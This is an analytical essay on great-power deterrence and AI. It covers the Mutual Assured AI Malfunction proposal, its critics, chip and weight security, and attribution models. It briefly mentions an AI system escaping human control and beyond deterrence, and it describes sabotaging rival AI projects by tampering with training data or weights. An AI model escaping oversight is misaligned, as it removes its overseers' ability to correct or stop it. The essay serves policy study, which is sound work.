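# Restricting destabilising AI capabilities to responsible actors: the deterrence argument and the problem of enforcement

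## What deterrence needs in order to work

Some strategists hold that deterrence between great powers can survive advanced artificial intelligence only if the most dangerous AI capabilities stay with governments that their rivals can hold to account. They say rogue states and extremist groups must not get these capabilities, because a threat of retaliation may not restrain such actors.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They write that MAIM requires destabilising capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors", and by rogue actors they mean "terrorist groups and small pariah states". One sentence earlier, they write of keeping decisions with "more responsible states", apparently treating responsible and rational as the same thing. Whether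 the two are the same depends on how deterrence works.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence is keeping an actor from doing something by making it expect that the act will leave it worse off or fail. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave these two methods their usual names, deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment is a threat to retaliate after the act, for example with a submarine that could destroy the attacker's cities. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. A stockpile of vaccine can deter an attacker in this way, as can a power grid whose operators have fixed the holes in its software, provided the attacker knows about these defences.

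In practice, deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment often depend on each other. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, gives the example of Western Europe in the Cold War. NATO had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw Pact, so both the threat to stop a Soviet advance and the threat to punish Moscow for one depended heavily on American nuclear weapons.

Much of the later writing on punishment starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which takes or stops something regardless of what the enemy wants, from the power to hurt, which works only by influencing the enemy's decision. Unlike brute force, the power to hurt works best when it is held in reserve. For the threat to work, the target must have something to lose, know which act will bring the harm, and believe that it can escape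 the harm by holding back. Schelling compares this to drivers at a crossing, each hoping that the other sees him, values his car and has control of it. He notes that the threat of a collision does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

### The basic condition

A small piece of arithmetic captures the logic of punishment. Let G be what the attacker gains from attacking, C the cost of the punishment, and p the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and punishes it. Suppose the attacker keeps G whether or not punishment follows, and gets nothing by refraining. Attacking is then worth G − p × C on average and refraining is worth 0, so the threat deters when

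p × C > G.

Suppose the gain from an attack, G, is 10 and the loss from punishment, C, is 100. If the probability of punishment, p, is 0.5, the expected punishment is 50, well above the gain, and the actor holds back. If p is 0.05, the expected punishment is only 5, and the actor is better off attacking. The break-even probability is G divided by C, here 10 per cent. A defender who could not raise p above 0.05 would have to threaten a punishment greater than 200 to deter the attack.

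*When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) sets out the standard expected-value reasoning for military planners. The adversary weights the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and compares defying the threat with complying. Threats of punishment increase the expected harm from defiance, while threats of denial reduce its expected benefit. If an attack has only a chance s of succeeding, the condition for deterrence therefore becomes p × C > s × G. With p still at 0.05, defences that cut s to 0.4 restore deterrence, because p × C is 5 and s × G is 4. So a state that can rarely trace its attackers may still deter them by making their attacks less likely to succeed.

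All of these quantities are the attacker's own estimates. A defender may be certain that it would retaliate and still fail to deter, because the attacker doubts it.

Setting the payoff for refraining at zero also assumes that a target that refrains will not be punished. Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) stresses that deterrence involves an offer to leave the target alone if it refrains, as well as a threat to punish it if it does not. If the target expects punishment with probability q even when it refrains, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × C > G. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.45, the threat is as weak as it was at p = 0.05. A government that has decided to destroy a group whatever the group does therefore has very little left to deter it with.

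### Where punishment fails

The George W. Bush administration wrote in its 2002 security strategy that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Trager and Zagorcheva identified three reasons people commonly hold this opinion. Terrorists are thought to be irrational, to want their goals too much to care about punishment, and to have no known location to retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that none of the three is generally true. The inequality implies somewhat more ways for deterrence to fail, few of which apply only to terrorists.

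Deterrence fails most obviously when the victim cannot tell who attacked. The chance of retaliation, p, is the chance of identifying the attacker times the chance of retaliating once the victim knows. If a state traces half of all attacks and retaliates against one in ten of those it traces, p is 0.05. Nuclear missile attacks are fairly easy to trace, because satellites detect launches and laboratories can analyse the debris of an explosion. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worry that AI could make attackers harder to identify through sophisticated cyberattacks, biological weapons that take a long time to show their effects, or disinformation that hides the perpetrator. Identification is harder still when many actors could have launched the same attack.

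Sometimes the victim knows who attacked, but the attacker has little that anyone can hold at risk, so C is small. A cell of twenty people in rented flats has much less to lose than a state with cities, an army and a ruling elite. Trager and Zagorcheva answer that major attacks need a long chain of preparation, and that some supporters along it are less committed than the attackers and have more to lose. They add that a state can hold political aims at risk even where it cannot reach lives or property. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals, and could threaten to withdraw that accommodation if it worked with al-Qaeda or Jemaah Islamiyah. The case carries over only to groups that want something a state could grant. Trager and Zagorcheva agree that deterrence is impossible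 where the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed.

A third weakness is that the side making the threat may not carry it out. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Retaliation usually hurts the side that carries it out, and a target that notices this will lower its estimate of p. Schelling's remedy is to give up the option of backing out, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Paradoxically, he adds, a government's threats may be easier to believe if it seems impulsive or slightly mad. Irrationality in the side under threat, however, makes that side harder to deter.

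Deterrence also requires that those threatened with punishment control the actions to be deterred. The planners whose doctrine Schaub discusses assume that these actions come from deliberate decisions, and leave out accidents and automatic responses. But an organisation's leaders may fear punishment while one of its members does not. If that member has the weapon, the inequality fails for him, and the leaders' fear does little to prevent an attack. Generous and colleagues extend the point to an AI system that has escaped human control, which is close to a literal version of Schelling's unmanned vehicle. Sanctions, legal liability and even force might have no effect on such a system.

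Finally, an attacker may welcome the punishment. The political scientist Robert Pape described many terrorists as willing to die and so beyond the fear of punishment "or of anything else". Schaub describes a school of thought which holds that leaders start conflicts abroad mainly to unite their followers at home. Such a leader may count retaliation as part of the gain. If so, C is negative, and raising p, which otherwise helps the defender, makes the attack more attractive.

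Whether an actor can be deterred depends on more than whether it is rational. A perfectly rational government that expects to remain anonymous will attack at p = 0.05, while a movement with extreme beliefs may hold back if it has territory to govern and a bargain it wants to keep. Deterrence does require an actor to respond to consequences to some degree, and Trager and Zagorcheva think most terrorist groups do, if not every individual in them, but this is far from sufficient. "Restricted to rational actors" is therefore too loose a test. A stricter test would be whether a rival could find the actor, hurt it and convince it that the threat is real.

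### Restraining intent and limiting capability

Deterrence leaves the means of attack in their owner's hands and tries to influence how the owner decides to use them. The alternative is to keep the owner from having the means. Schelling illustrates the difference with a jail, which can be used to keep criminals off the street or to frighten people out of crime. The first purpose is measured by how many criminals are behind bars, and the second by how few people the authorities have to lock up.

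Hendrycks and colleagues propose using mutual threats of sabotage to constrain the intent of the great powers. Because rogue actors are "less predictable", they argue that governments should limit those actors' capabilities instead. But an actor that outsiders cannot predict may still weigh costs carefully, so it may be possible to deter. The argument for limiting capabilities does not depend on rogue actors being impossible to deter, though. If one mistake could kill a million people, a government may reasonably prefer not to rely on its reading of a small group's motives.

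Limiting capability is easy to confuse with deterrence by denial because people often talk of "denying" weapons to terrorists. In deterrence by denial, the attacker has the weapon but expects the attack to fail. Nonproliferation is policy that keeps a dangerous capability, or the inputs to it, from spreading to more actors, so the would-be attacker never gets the weapon and p, C and G no longer matter.

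Nonproliferation still requires someone to judge intent, but earlier, when a supplier or a licensing office decides whom to trust. Even states that watch each other closely have a poor record of judging intent. Schaub describes errors in both directions. In 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter in a public speech, and an invasion followed. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to deter an American attack that he believed was coming, and provoked a crisis. Schaub also warns that analysts tend to infer intentions from capabilities, which are easier to see. Because AI has so many civilian uses, that habit would cast suspicion on many ordinary buyers.

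### The AI capabilities in question

Four terms recur in attempts to restrict AI. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Governments can try to count and withhold these chips because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

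The capabilities that writers on the subject usually call destabilising threaten deterrence in different ways.

Large-scale cyberattack comes up most often. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hack that makes digital thermostats cycle on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. They note that operations as sophisticated as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, have required highly skilled operatives or the resources of a state, and they expect AI to put such operations within reach of far more people. Such attacks may also be hard to trace, which would lower p for each potential attacker. A great power with this capability poses a separate problem, because a state that lost its electricity but none of its cities might not be able to threaten nuclear war convincingly in reply.

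AI help with biological weapons could range from step-by-step guidance on making a pathogen to advice on obtaining materials and spreading it. Pathogens replicate, so an attacker with few resources can do great damage with a small release, and the delay before people fall ill gives the attacker time to disappear. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues judged that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation, but added that this might be true only of the technology at the time.

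Tools that could find or disable nuclear forces would directly weaken the threat of punishment. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping enough weapons safe to retaliate after the worst attack the other can mount, so states hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI making the ocean "transparent", locating the launchers, or guiding a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived. A state that struck first could then expect little or no punishment. Even the suspicion that a rival has such tools might be dangerous, because a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. Replacing the forces is slow. The United States, for example, began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and, according to Generous and colleagues, planned to finish it in 2031. This danger comes almost entirely from great powers.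 A militia that learned a submarine's position could do very little about it, so keeping such tools from small groups would not remove the threat the tools pose to deterrence.

Automated AI research matters because it could produce the other capabilities, and some that nobody has thought of, faster than rivals can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. They calculate that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that believes it is a few months behind has reason to doubt that it will be able to punish anyone by the end of that year, and therefore has reason to act while it still can.

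## The 2025 proposal to combine deterrence among great powers with denial to everyone else

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at the time. They want to stop the great powers from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.

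### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents and dictate terms to them, while one that built it and lost control would endanger everybody. In either case, rivals would do better to sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that foresees this has less reason to start. They compare this to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

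The escalation ladder starts with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI project is doing and where it is weak. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state may turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Physical strikes on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably be unnecessary. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

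In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they think such attacks would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability already exists and that keeping it from causing a war will take work. They want states to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow some inspection. Their most frequent example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research.

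### Rational, responsible and accountable

The phrase "restricted to rational actors" comes from the paper's discussion of chip smuggling. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. Whoever has enough high-end AI chips can build or run AI systems with destabilising capabilities.
2. Smuggling takes chips out of the control of more responsible states, and some may reach terrorist groups or small pariah states.
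3. MAIM requires destabilising capabilities to be restricted to rational actors.
4. Nobody can rely on terrorist groups and small pariah states to act rationally.
5. States that want to preserve MAIM must therefore stop the smuggling.

Premise 2 is about responsible states and premise 3 is about rational actors. The argument holds only if these are the same actors, or at least if every irresponsible actor is irrational. Hendrycks and colleagues do not show either.

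A rational actor, in the minimal sense that deterrence requires, considers the advantages and disadvantages of its options when deciding what to do. David Abecassis uses the word this way in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). A responsible actor uses a dangerous capability with care and for acceptable ends. An accountable actor is one that others can identify and force to answer for what it does.

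A rule that restricted dangerous capabilities to rational actors would still let some criminals have them. For example, a ransomware gang that locks hospitals' computers for money might operate from a country that never extradites its members, set each ransom at what the victim can pay, and avoid targets that might provoke a military response. Such a gang is rational by any ordinary standard, but it is neither responsible nor accountable.

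Responsibility does not fit the proposal well either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and they worry that a great power might lose control of its own AI in a hurried race. If the great powers could trust one another to be well-intentioned and careful, they would have little need for MAIM. Accountability best explains which states fall on which side of the proposal's line, since a great power has data centres, territory and a government that its rivals can find, although some small pariah states would also pass that test.

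### The three levers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors, taking nuclear, chemical and biological weapons controls as their models.

Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors. The proposed measures include records of who owns each chip, inspections of data centres, tamper-evident cameras that run day and night, and larger penalties for breaking export rules. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed or disabled obsolete chips. Chips could also have security features, such as location reporting. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could add some of these through firmware updates, without redesigning the hardware.

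Information security protects model weights from theft. It matters because a group that could never afford to train a frontier model might still steal one.

AI security is aimed at malicious users who have neither chips nor weights of their own and ask a company's model for help. The precedent is DNA synthesis firms, which screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to give AI companies incentives to detect and block malicious use in a similar way.

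Specialists grade the security of model weights against theft on a scale that runs up to SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states. Hendrycks and colleagues prioritise SL3 or SL4, which should stop non-state groups and disloyal employees. They regard security that would stop a superpower as implausible, because many researchers at American AI companies have family or backgrounds in rival countries and many others would fail to get a security clearance. The time and money needed for such security would also slow the companies down.

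MAIM gives them a further reason to accept this, because rivals have to be able to see into one another's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states against hardening AI development in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The ideal AI company would therefore keep terrorists out while remaining partly visible to Chinese or American intelligence.

Combining deterrence with denial requires a wide gap between the capabilities of terrorist groups and those of superpowers. The paper predicts that AI will spread sophisticated cyberattack skills widely. If that happens before defences improve, security that stops today's criminal groups may not stop their successors, and security strong enough to stop those successors may start to shut out superpowers too. The three levers would then conflict with the mutual visibility that MAIM needs.

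### Would sabotage deter a determined state?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the policy research institute RAND, made one of the earliest objections in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI programme under threat suffers essentially the same harm as one hit by a MAIM attack, the "loss of the program". If so, the threat gives a state little reason to halt.

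The inequality for deterrence, p × C > s × G, shows how serious this is. Let G be the value of winning the race, s the chance that the project survives sabotage, and p × C the expected harm from sabotage beyond the loss of the project itself. Suppose a government values winning at 1,000 and expects sabotage to succeed 95 per cent of the time. Racing still has an expected gain of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. If the saboteur does nothing except destroy the project, C is close to zero and the threat does not deter. (This leaves out the money a state would save by halting early, which counts in MAIM's favour.)

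Abecassis doubts that sabotage would succeed anywhere near 95 per cent of the time. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from a saved copy. He notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites and owners, some of whom could cut the power before an attack reached them. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this slowed AI development and never stopped it.

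If sabotage mainly causes delay, the threat would need to include attacks on other things the state values. Abecassis points out that this turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Sabotage would slow the state's AI project and force it to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research. Threats tied to an intelligence recursion might also push it towards less dangerous methods. A state that carried on anyway would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state expecting this response would race at all costs.

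This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time. It is a weaker defence of deterrence because, as Abecassis said, the extra harm needed to change a determined state's mind would have to come largely from the upper part of the escalation ladder.

### Retaliation and attribution

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can very likely strike back. AI development, by contrast, advances in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. An AI-enabled attack may be hard to trace, and nobody knows how well a country's means of retaliation would survive one.

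Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Unlike MAD, MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". It works by pre-emption, with a state disabling a rival's project when the project looks like an imminent threat. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who the saboteur was.

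The reply is correct that a saboteur does not need to be able to strike back after being attacked. But the saboteur does have to worry about retaliation by the victim, as Wildeford and Delaney also objected. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering crippling an American data centre would have to weigh that risk, and might decide that an American lead in AI was the smaller one. Anonymity may protect the saboteur at lower levels of escalation, but a missile strike is much harder to disguise.

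The two sides also mean somewhat different things by attribution. Wildeford and Delaney worry about tracing attacks carried out with AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage of an AI project need not be traceable. Both can be right, because being able to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project anonymously would not help to find an unknown group that had used AI to shut down a power grid.

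### Observation

Good intelligence matters more for pre-emption than for retaliation, because a state that pre-empts has to act on an estimate of what its rival is about to achieve rather than respond to an attack that has already happened.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that such estimates will often be wrong. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are harder to see and can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Washington might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to superintelligence.

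Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to notice, that they would have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, and that the same spying can be used to steal a rival's methods. Each government may also expect its rival to attack if the rival believes it is falling behind, and so decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect agreed inspections to improve visibility, and think getting from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence would take months or years, long enough to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

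Abolishing MAIM would not make China's laboratories any easier to see. But a policy of pre-emptive sabotage makes misreading them much more dangerous, since a mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. Inspections would reduce that danger, but they do not yet exist, and Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. States are meant to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need the information inspections would provide to make that threat well.

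Delaney later tried to quantify the dispute. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he separates the forecast that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that states should encourage it, and breaks the forecast into three claims. He estimates a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 per cent, and if those attacks happen, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives the forecast a probability of roughly 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a forecast can be fairly unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

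### Alternatives to the threat of sabotage

Several writers have since questioned whether the great powers need to threaten each other's AI projects. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites the proposal as an example of the "hype" about how AI will affect deterrence.

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes the danger more seriously but objects that Hendrycks and Khoja rule out trust without considering whether a state could build trust. The United States might try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow.

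Patell and Guest acknowledge that a promise that binds the United States today might mean little once AI had made the country overwhelmingly powerful, and that a later government might not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. These measures would probably not reassure a rival enough if it were certain that America would gain such power and wanted to use it against that rival. But a real government would be unsure on both points, and Patell and Guest think a modest increase in its confidence might prevent a war. They also note that experts disagree widely about the chance of a preventive attack, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top of the range.

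Two of the original RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, have proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and call for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

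Resilience is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires, because MAIM depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Resilience also helps against rogue actors, since data centres and networks that could keep working through a great power's attack should usually survive a weaker group's attack, even if no one can predict or identify the group. Assurances between Washington and Beijing would not protect against such a group.

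### Which rogue projects sabotage could stop

If MAIM works by disabling projects in advance, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, premise 3 of the smuggling argument is doubtful, because a data centre without electricity cannot train a model, whatever its owner believes. Suppose a small pariah state smuggled in 50,000 advanced chips and put them in one large building. The building would use so much power and give off so much heat that rivals would have a good chance of finding it. Unless the state had nuclear weapons or a powerful protector, attacking the building would also be less risky than attacking a project in China or the United States.

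Rationality would still help. A government that weighs consequences might stop after a warning, while one that does not might keep rebuilding, forcing rivals to attack repeatedly. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the lower rungs of the ladder will work as warnings. MAIM is therefore easier and less violent when its targets are rational, but this does not mean that sabotage fails against irrational ones.

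Sabotage is much less useful against a small operation. Training a frontier model takes a huge concentration of chips, but running a finished copy takes far fewer. A group that stole the weights of a model able to help with a biological weapon could keep them on ordinary storage and run the model on a few rented machines. Satellite images might show nothing, and destroying one copy would leave any others intact. If rivals had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the rest, the chance that the capability survived would be 10 per cent with one copy and about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰) with 20.

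So there is a good argument for keeping some capabilities from rogue actors, but unlike the one in the smuggling passage, it depends on how hard the capability is to find and destroy. It applies to a careful, rational group as much as to a fanatical one. It also makes information security and AI security more important relative to compute security. Chip controls work best against large projects, which sabotage might stop anyway, although they also limit how many copies of a stolen model a group can run. Even good information security may only delay the spread of a capability because, as the policy researcher Helen Toner objects, the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

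The two halves of the proposal can conflict when one great power steals a model from another. Wildeford and Delaney expect that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it keep up. A reader defending the paper in the comments on their essay replied that stealing weights is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may stabilise deterrence between great powers, but it sets back nonproliferation, because the weights are then in two places and a terrorist group needs to get into only one of them.

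## Why deterrence weakens as more actors become able to attack

Each additional actor able to mount a particular attack adds a suspect when one happens. Punishment requires attribution, even if MAIM may not, so doubt about the culprit lowers p in the condition p × C > G. Having more capable actors also makes it more likely that one of them will attack, and that a great power will mistake a third party's attack for a rival's.

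### Suspects and evidence

An invented example shows how much the number of suspects matters. Suppose n actors could have carried out a cyberattack, and each is equally likely to have done it. Investigators pick one of them and compare it with the evidence, such as the style of the malicious code. The evidence matches a guilty suspect 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 5 per cent of the time. If this suspect matches, the chance that it is guilty is

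0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05(n − 1)).

The probability that a suspect who matches is the attacker is about 95 per cent with two suspects, 67 per cent with ten and 32 per cent with 40. The test is equally good each time, but a longer list contains more innocent actors who would match by accident. With 39 innocent suspects, about two would match.

A government that retaliated only when it was at least 75 per cent sure could act with seven suspects but not with eight. To be as sure with 40 suspects as with two, its investigators would have to cut the rate of false matches from 5 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. A second, equally good and independent test would make them 89 per cent sure with 40 suspects. But an attacker who plants one false clue can plant another, so two clues that agree may not be independent.

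The formula also shows roughly how tight a restriction on dangerous capabilities would have to be. Reducing the number of suspects from 40 to 10 doubles the investigators' confidence in a match, but reducing it from 1,000 to 900 raises their confidence only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, which is too little to be useful.

In practice, some suspects are more likely than others to be responsible. Investigators pay more attention to states and groups that have attacked before, and potential attackers know this.

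### Hiding behind other attackers

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how attackers take advantage of one another's reputations, using a game with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it chooses whether to take it. The defender then sees evidence, which may be misleading or may suggest that nothing happened, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

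The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. It may fail to notice an attack, as Iran did when its engineers blamed faulty parts for the damage Stuxnet was doing to their centrifuges. Or it may blame the wrong attacker. The first suspect in the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee was a lone Romanian called Guccifer 2.0, but US authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had been posing as him.

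An attacker in the model compares its gain with how much attacking raises its risk of punishment. This is the earlier condition (p − q) × C > G, where q is the chance of punishment for an actor that refrains, and C is set to 1. The defender gains by hitting the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one. If the gain is worth a quarter of the cost of a mistake, the defender retaliates only when more than 75 per cent sure.

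Baliga and colleagues' main result is that attackers embolden one another. For illustration, suppose there are two potential attackers, A and B, and evidence points to the real culprit 80 per cent of the time and to the other 20 per cent. If A and B attack equally often, evidence against B is right 80 per cent of the time. But if A starts attacking four times as often as B, so many of A's attacks look like B's that evidence against B is right only half the time. A defender who needs to be 75 per cent sure then stops retaliating against B. B therefore attacks more often, which makes evidence against A less reliable.

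This process stops before everyone attacks all the time, because suspicion depends on how active each attacker is relative to the others. If A and B both doubled their attacks, neither would look less guilty than before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, if one attacker becomes keener to attack, all of them attack at least as often as before.

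Their proof holds the number of attackers fixed, but a newcomer is much like an existing player whose willingness to attack rises from zero. On that reading, a small state or group that acquires a capability makes every other actor that has it harder to deter, including great powers. This happens even if the newcomer is rational, as long as it is a plausible suspect.

Some evidence suggests that states think this way. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was easy to blame because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues argue that North Korea's and Iran's records made these attacks less risky for Russia. But investigators identified Russia as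 the attacker in both cases, so the examples are better evidence that attackers try to hide behind one another than that they succeed.

A defender cannot safely focus on its most aggressive enemies. If the United States assumed that every attack came from China or Russia, anyone else could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that such a policy tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive and risks retaliation against the wrong party.

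### Why better attribution does not always help

The natural remedy is to get better at identifying attackers, which Baliga and colleagues show usually, but not always, strengthens deterrence. In their model, reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks when the defender can correctly identify who carried them out.

A new clue can weaken deterrence even if it never gives a false alarm. In one example, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers after 75 per cent of real attacks, but also 25 per cent of the time when there has been no attack. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it after only a quarter of attacks. When the servers look suspicious and the snippet is missing, American officials now have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less often. North Korea responds by attacking at a third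 of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender misidentifies them. In another example, Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer be sure enough of who attacked to retaliate against either country, so both attack whenever they can.

A defender does better if it can commit in advance to a policy on retaliation, for example through a published military doctrine. The best policy is to retaliate more after clear evidence and sometimes less after ambiguous evidence. Under this policy, the defender directs the extra threats at attackers who are easy to identify or sensitive to retaliation. These may not be the most aggressive attackers.

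So a state facing many potential attackers has options besides reducing their number, but it is hard to say how much those options would achieve in practice. The model assumes that attackers roughly know how good the defender's evidence is, and that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. The paper's cases show that each kind of mistake happens, but Baliga and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the mistakes are.

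### More potential attackers, more attacks

Even with perfect attribution, deterrence would have to work on more actors. Suppose each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking each year, independently of the others. With ten actors, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. With 1,000 actors, it rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To bring it back down to 1 per cent, deterrence would have to reduce each actor's yearly chance of attacking to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the original figure.

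This calculation assumes that actors decide independently whether to attack. If Baliga and colleagues are right, each actor's 0.1 per cent chance of attacking rises as more actors become able to attack, because each new actor gives the others more cover. If the extra cover doubled everyone's chance to 0.2 per cent, the yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 actors would be 86 per cent.

Attacks may also have a common cause. Suppose all 1,000 actors depend on the same flaw in a widely used program, and such a flaw appears in one year out of every 1,000. Each actor's chance of attacking is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the chance of at least one attack is also 0.1 per cent, because all 1,000 attack in the same year. The average number of attacks is the same as in the independent case, but the defender has to prepare for a rare mass attack instead of more frequent attacks by one or a few actors.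 AI could produce either pattern. Many groups might rely on the same model, in which case its developer could stop them all by fixing its safeguards.

The calculation also treats all actors as alike. If 990 of the 1,000 would never attack anyone, keeping the capability from them would not prevent any attacks. If they had it, they would still make attribution harder, unless investigators could tell which 990 they were.

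### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two powers into fighting each other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged. During the Cold War, the main fear about catalytic war was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war ever happened, and many people considered the idea unworkable.

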